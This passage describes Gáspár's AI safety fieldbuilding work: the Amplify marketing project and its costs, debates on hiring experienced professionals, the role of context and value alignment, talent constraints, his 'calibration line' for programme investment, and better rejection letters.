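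He applied the same standard to the IASEAI conference, which Stuart Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held in Paris in February 2025. In an August 2025 post, Gáspár praised it for bringing together people who work on AI safety and AI ethics, but complained that it did little to help them meet. He attributes 70 to 90 per cent of such a conference's potential value to networking. At an event with hundreds of people, attendees are unlikely to meet the 20 most relevant to their work by chance, so he wanted the organisers to use an app such as Swapcard to let people browse profiles and book meetings. He had also heard that only a couple of the roughly 650 participants worked in government. A reader replied that the funding had arrived only in late 2024, too late for many senior officials to fit the conference into their schedules, and that IASEAI was seriously considering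 Swapcard for 2026.

### Amplify and the case for marketing

Courses and summits need participants, and Gáspár believes that EA and AI safety groups badly neglect marketing. Fieldbuilders can easily reach students through university newsletters and careers fairs, but they have no similar channels for experienced professionals. He co-founded Amplify with Milán Alexy to help groups with marketing. It began as a project within the Hungarian groups, whose early campaigns each cost less than $400. By November 2025, it had worked with more than 40 organisations.

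Amplify sets up online adverts, writes the messages and follow-up emails, and afterwards works out what the campaign achieved for the money. Each client costs it about $1,000, and it normally asks the client to pay half. It also recommends spending $500 to $1,000 on the adverts themselves. In *Runway till January* (2025), Gáspár and his co-director Paul Dodd reported more than 3,000 expressions of interest in courses and programmes, each from someone who left a name and email address and asked to know more.

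The later outcomes are more impressive but involve very few people. A campaign for EA Netherlands brought in three course participants, two of whom signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income, at about $570 per pledge. A campaign for MARS, a selective research fellowship in Cambridge, produced one successful applicant for about $1,700. In Hungary, two people who came to a course through adverts later joined AI Safety Hungary's paid staff.

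Amplify also quoted a Hungarian estimate of $25 to $30 per course participant and roughly $100 per highly engaged graduate. It warned that the figures were old and came from a country where adverts are relatively cheap, so they don't represent current costs.

Amplify assumed, in what it called a very conservative estimate, that a tenth of the 3,000 people took a course. Gáspár's rule of thumb of one to five career moves per hundred participants would then give roughly 3 to 15 moves. Forty campaigns at $1,500 to $2,000 each, including adverts, would cost $60,000 to $80,000, or about $4,000 to $27,000 per move. This leaves out the cost of the courses, and some campaigns promoted other things, but even the higher figure would be cheap if these people would not have found the field otherwise.

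The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had helped pay for Amplify's start, declined to keep funding it. The fund wasn't sure that Amplify was better than an ordinary agency, expected much of the demand to come from less valuable projects, and didn't find the cost per attendee competitive. Amplify answered that it charges $50 an hour, while ordinary agencies charge $150 to $250 and don't know the field. Adam Jones, who had worked with many outside agencies at BlueDot, agreed that explaining AI safety to them had taken a lot of time.

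David Moss of Rethink Priorities said his own research team had run into funders who don't want to pay for services to small groups below their funding bar, but expect large organisations to pay for those services themselves. Amplify admitted that it had subsidised too many volunteer-run groups, had been slow to collect data, and should have looked harder for paying clients.

In the appeal, the team warned that Amplify would have to pause or close in January. On 30 December it added that larger paying projects had removed that risk, though it could no longer offer free or subsidised work. Gáspár had planned to leave for EA UK at the end of the year but keep joining strategy calls.

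Some readers on the EA Forum doubted that social media was a good place to recruit. One objection was that the platforms harm their users and society. Gáspár replied that this is a separate question from whether adverts attract talent cheaply. He also said short posts can be accurate and lead people to longer material. Another objection was that users don't want to click through to another site. He answered that they can leave their details in a form inside the platform and read the follow-up email later. He acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to attract the most talent per dollar, and that Amplify was only running small tests of LinkedIn against Facebook and Instagram adverts.

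Adverts don't guarantee more graduates either. AI Safety Hungary's growing use of them brought many more applicants but no lasting rise in completions, so marketing was evidently not the only thing limiting how many people finished the course.

### Will newcomers arrive in time?

This work takes time to pay off, and some people doubt there is enough time left. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of those who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems as researchers. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment, where most local groups work.

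One person replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it, which newcomers can still contribute to. The same person added that capable recruits will use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they don't need five years of experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but argued that mentors and collaborators gain little from someone who can't contribute to research, so such a person will get fewer chances to advance. The commenter also thought an AI agent would soon be able to do the job of anyone without some minimum knowledge of the field.

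Another participant had often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, and thought the objection mattered mainly for groups that work with school pupils. If that is typical, an introductory course is worth running even on short timelines. But these are the quick cases, and Gáspár gives no timeframe for his one to five in a hundred, saying only that they move "eventually". He does consider short timelines when he discusses whom to recruit. He thinks PhD students are on average worth more to the field than younger students because advanced AI may arrive soon, and Amplify said in its appeal that senior professionals were needed most.

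## Why capable people are turned away, and whom programmes should support

Amplify said the field needs senior professionals most, yet many of them struggle to get in. Gáspár's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025) describes a pattern he had heard from dozens of people at EAGx conferences. They took an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for highly selective jobs, including some at Open Philanthropy. Employers rejected them early and without feedback, even for posts that were junior for their experience. The applicants then began to doubt whether they could contribute at all.

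Gáspár says people with the right skills are turned away because employers also look for context and value alignment, which newcomers either lack or don't show. He set aside applicants who lack the skills, have a weak CV or manage their time badly in a work test. He thinks anyone who keeps reaching the later rounds will probably get a job eventually.

### What he means by context

Context is familiarity with the field. For Gáspár, it includes knowing what the organisations do and how each expects its work to reduce risk. It also includes the main books, people and concepts, such as AI takeoff (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). A newcomer should also know some history, such as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, and why many people in AI safety now keep their distance from EA.

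He also counts volunteering, posting on the forums and going to conferences. This mixes what people know with how long they have been involved. An employer has good reason to want someone who understands the field, but going to conferences is only a rough sign of that.

Skills are the ability to do the work, and value alignment means sharing the organisation's broad goals. Hiring managers want to know whether a candidate takes catastrophic risks seriously, and how much they would have to argue with that person about strategy. People with a lot of context usually share these goals, because those who don't are less likely to get involved. But someone can have context without value alignment. Gáspár's example in *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much* (2026) is Matthew Barnett, who knows the field well and disagrees with many of its views.

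Gáspár thinks context matters most in fieldbuilding, management, broad strategy research, theoretical technical research and fundraising from the field's own donors. He expects it to matter less in operations, communications, experimental technical research and specialisms such as information security. It should also matter less in junior posts, since an organisation can guide a young recruit. Yet experienced people can't get junior posts either, possibly because they are competing with the many young people who, he says, already have plenty of context.

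His own hiring fits the theory. In *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants* (2026), he published the email he had sent to people he rejected for the ENAIS director job. The strongest candidates tended to have worked in AI safety fieldbuilding, taken courses in the subject and attended several EAG conferences. Some other applicants had more impressive careers than his but no experience of this kind of work, and some seemed to lack context and contacts. This was a fieldbuilding job, where he expects context to matter most, so it is weak evidence of how other employers choose.

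### Hiring without adverts

Newcomers with few contacts also miss out on many jobs. Gáspár guessed that 30 to 50 per cent of paid roles in the movement are filled outside open hiring rounds. Sometimes an organisation asks its contacts to recommend a few candidates. It may also start paying a volunteer, or give a small contract to someone it met at a conference and later hire them. His estimate also included people who raise money for their own projects.

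Conor Barnes replied that the share depends heavily on seniority. He estimated that more than 80 per cent of senior hires happen without a public advert, compared with about 20 per cent of junior ones. The two men's estimates are compatible if between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior, but both are impressions, and neither man offered data. If Barnes is right, an experienced professional who only answers adverts misses four out of five senior jobs. Some of those jobs may never have been open to anyone else, because the people who hold them created them.

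Gáspár explains that open hiring rounds take a lot of time. Organisations in the field often hold several interviews, set paid work tests and run trials that last a day or a week. A friend told him about one organisation that flew its top two candidates to its office for a week. Organisations are this careful partly because firing someone can worry their funders. Asking around is quicker, and in such a small field hiring managers think they can find most of the suitable people that way. Gáspár thinks the community relies too much on personal connections, but he expects open hiring to become more common as it grows.

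### His advice to job seekers

Gáspár therefore tells people not to rely on applications alone. He recommends EAG and EAGx conferences even to people with no interest in the rest of EA, since he estimates that about half of the attendees and content focus on AI safety. Those who travel to one could arrive a week early and work from a local shared office. He also suggests joining small volunteer projects and regularly asking people who know the field for feedback on one's plans.

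He warns that finding a job in AI safety often takes much longer than in other fields. One reader, a professional in her fifties, said she was prepared for 6 to 12 months.

Gáspár also suggested that experienced newcomers should team up with young people who know the field but couldn't raise money for an ambitious project on their own. Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* also describes mid-career people as lacking context and young people as lacking skills and experience. The closest programme Gáspár could find was Agile for Good, which connects younger people in EA and AI safety with experienced consultants. He gave no example of such a pair getting a project funded.

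He also tells applicants not to pretend to be more or less worried about AI than they are, because they wouldn't do well in a place where they can't be honest. This is sensible, but if hiring managers want to avoid arguments about strategy, an applicant who openly disagrees with them will miss out on some jobs.

Studying can also become a way to put off applying. Patrick Gruban, speaking for Successif, which helps mid-career and senior professionals move into AI risk work, said some of its clients have impostor syndrome and spend too long learning concepts when something else is holding them back. In a later exchange on the forum, Gáspár learned that some newcomers may take "context" to mean technical knowledge and sign up for technical courses they don't need. He agreed that this would be a problem.

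Some people can help without joining the community. A reader called LeahC introduces organisations working on policy to lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience. She recommended hiring specialists for short projects so that both sides can find out whether they want to continue. Barnes urged people not to judge their impact by whether they have a job in the movement.

### Language, age and politics

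David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, disagreed with part of Gáspár's account. He wants to hire people who care about impact, take AI risk seriously and have thought about how soon advanced AI might arrive. He doesn't mind if they know little about the community's people, events or vocabulary.

Gáspár asked whether candidates would still need at least some of the terms. Kristoffersson said they should know "x-risk", but otherwise he cared whether they understood the ideas. For example, a candidate should understand that AI might develop very fast, but needn't know the phrase "takeoff speed". He added that in-group language gives members a sense of belonging and shuts other people out. Gáspár welcomed the distinction between terms and ideas, which makes much of his reading list unnecessary for this employer. However, Kristoffersson had deliberately set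 out to hire more widely, and he warned job seekers that he might be in a minority.

Geoffrey Miller thought Gáspár had overlooked age and ideological bias. He said he had often met young people in EA who assume that older people are closed-minded and hard to work with. He also said that, in practice, showing value alignment means showing left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism, which he thought had no logical connection to AI safety.

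The first complaint didn't match the experience of Gruban, who had just turned 50. He had to learn how younger colleagues communicate, but found this much like any other change of field. He agreed that the EA community leans left, though he thought AI safety charities lean left less than other charities. He took some time to realise that being the only person in the room with a different view didn't make him unwelcome. He accepted that organisations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very like their founders.

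Two people's experiences don't settle how common the bias is. But Gáspár's own post gives Miller some support, because he expected hiring managers to judge applicants partly by their age group. He thought that for some senior roles they would prefer a less experienced person with more context, partly because they think older people's minds are harder to change. He added that this belief is probably true on average, even if it isn't true of the reader.

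### Is context really the obstacle?

Gáspár thinks people can gain context fairly quickly. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, said this could take much longer for senior jobs. Someone from quantitative finance might have excellent skills for grantmaking, but would still need to learn how the field is funded and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies for reducing risk.

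An interview study, *AI safety is maturing* (2026), gives a more optimistic picture for generalists, who work in areas such as management or operations. Several participants said that a competent senior professional can gain enough context for most of these roles in weeks. Professional judgement, outside contacts and organisational experience take years, and sometimes decades, to build. Rowlands's example was a specialised job, so both views could be right.

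If the participants are right, employers who reject senior generalists for lack of context are turning away experience that takes years to build over knowledge that new hires could pick up in their first months. Gáspár's theory might then correctly explain why employers reject these candidates, even though rejecting them is a mistake. An employer might still reasonably refuse to hire someone who doesn't share its goals, since there is less reason to think a few weeks of reading would change that.

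None of this shows how often context decides an application. Gáspár's main example is a skilled professional whom Open Philanthropy rejected in the first round for a chief of staff job. After attending an EAG conference, the professional said they now understood why. Gáspár also noted that BlueDot often rejects promising applicants to its courses, then accepts them on their third attempt. He couldn't tell whether they had gained context or just put more effort into the application.

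Competition alone explains many rejections. One commenter on Roman's overview described employers with 300 to 500 applicants for each position. An employer that interviews 20 out of 400 applicants rejects 95 per cent in the first round, and many of those rejected may be about as good as the people it interviews.

Location also rules out strong candidates. Moneer, who works at Successif, said he could recommend fewer than a tenth of his best candidates for senior operations jobs that had recently opened in San Francisco and London, because the rest wouldn't move. Others can't get a visa, or need an income within three months. A contributor to the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* asked whether the field was selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty.

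Peter Drotos, who works in hardware, had spent 5 to 15 hours a week on his career change for two years and was still waiting for an offer that met his own standard. He said lack of context hadn't held back his job applications, which fits Gáspár's view that context matters less in niche fields. The lack had been a problem earlier, when he was trying to gain context, because applicants for careers advice and EAGx conferences were expected to have some already.

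In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience said entering the field was the most complicated career transition they had made. Context is probably one of several reasons, and it matters more in some jobs than in others.

### Is AI safety "talent-constrained"?

People in the field often say that it lacks talent. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls AI safety "very talent constrained", and also mentions countless stories of mid-career professionals who want to break in. In May 2026 BlueDot held a panel called "AI Safety Needs Generalists". According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, the message frustrated some attendees, especially those who had just been rejected from a residency for generalists.

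Gáspár thinks the phrase misleads newcomers. In forum comments written after late August 2026, he said it can sound as if the field is short of broadly capable people, which he doesn't believe. Someone on the hiring side had described a shortage that Gáspár agreed was "technically still a talent constraint". He accepted that few people combine the necessary skills, experience, context, contacts and location, but he thought newcomers mostly miss this nuance.

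His version is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job. It also fits *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring needs. The review found strong programmes that bring young technical researchers into the field, but too few senior researchers to mentor them and weaker support for people entering policy. A recent graduate and an experienced research manager would therefore face very different job markets, although the same slogan is applied to both.

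### The calibration line

Gáspár argues that programmes that help people into the field should decide how much to spend on each person based on that person's skills, context and value alignment at the time. He calls the right amount the calibration line. Programmes overinvest if they spend more than this, and underinvest if they neglect someone promising.

One of his examples of overinvestment is a 12-week course for a mid-career professional who has never come across AI safety. He would offer a short introduction first and let those who are still interested choose something longer. Another example is a year-long fellowship for a senior academic who is new to the subject. He had heard of an academic who accepted one to study AI governance, treated it as a side project and then went back to their original research. He also counts retreats for local communities as overinvestment.

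A four-week EA course suits a student who has just heard about EA and wants to learn more, and Gáspár considers this close to the minimum that can do any good. Three months of full-time research with close mentorship is expensive but can be worth it if the programme is very selective and participants already know something about AI safety. He also praises High Impact Professionals, which accepts 11 to 14 per cent of applicants and keeps costs down by having former participants volunteer to help run its programmes.

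Underinvestment is harder to see because it includes help that nobody gave. Gáspár's examples include promising people whom selective research programmes overlook and newcomers who get poor careers advice from advisers with too little experience.

The line is easy to draw only if a programme can judge people in advance. Gáspár expects the top 1 to 5 per cent of graduates to account for most of a programme's impact, but concedes that organisers won't always know who they are, so he allows that overinvesting may make sense for a programme with enough money. Suppose extra support costs $1,000 per person and 3 participants in 100 will go on to do important work. Supporting all 100 costs about $33,000 for each of those three. That could still be a good use of money if the support helps those three a lot, even though spending on the other 97 looks wasteful.

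A reader, GV, added that it can be rational to overinvest while testing a new programme, before anyone knows how best to support its participants. Selection may also be getting harder. Moneer said applicants now polish their answers with AI, which makes it harder to judge whether they share an organisation's goals.

Programmes can reduce the problem by starting with something inexpensive to run and offering more to those who stay keen, as several of Gáspár's examples do. They can't remove it, because a busy professional who would have done excellent work may drop out at the first stage. The calibration line is therefore more useful for spotting obvious mismatches than for setting a budget. Gáspár considers this one of the easier problems, and thinks it is harder to work out how to support people once a programme has decided to invest in them.

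Moneer suggested that job seekers could use the same framework to decide how much of their own time to invest, and where. Gáspár liked the idea.

### Better rejection letters

Even a well-calibrated programme rejects most applicants, and Gáspár thinks these rejections could be more helpful. In June 2026 he offered his ENAIS rejection email as a model for employers who can't write to everyone individually. In it, he described what the strongest candidates had in common, gave the main reasons for rejecting others, and linked to articles on finding work in the field. He also told applicants not to conclude that they were unsuited to similar roles. Several applicants told him they appreciated the email.

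A mid-career grantmaker who commented on Roman's overview had a similar idea after applying to Coefficient Giving. The rejection included detailed feedback but nothing about how to enter the field. A former classmate who worked there sent links to careers organisations, and the grantmaker later completed a BlueDot course and thought they would have been very unlikely to continue without those links. Employers could add the same links to a standard rejection letter with almost no effort, and this would also reach applicants who don't know anyone at the organisation.

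*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) makes the same case for fellowships and provides two templates. One reader pointed out that organisations often look for very similar abilities, so they and their applicants repeat a lot of work when every role has a full hiring process.

Applicants can't tell from general feedback which of the reasons applied to them. Gáspár recommends that those who get an interview ask for feedback before it ends, which he thinks works better than emailing after the decision. He would also like rejected applicants to have somewhere to support each other, whether or not they still want to work in AI safety.
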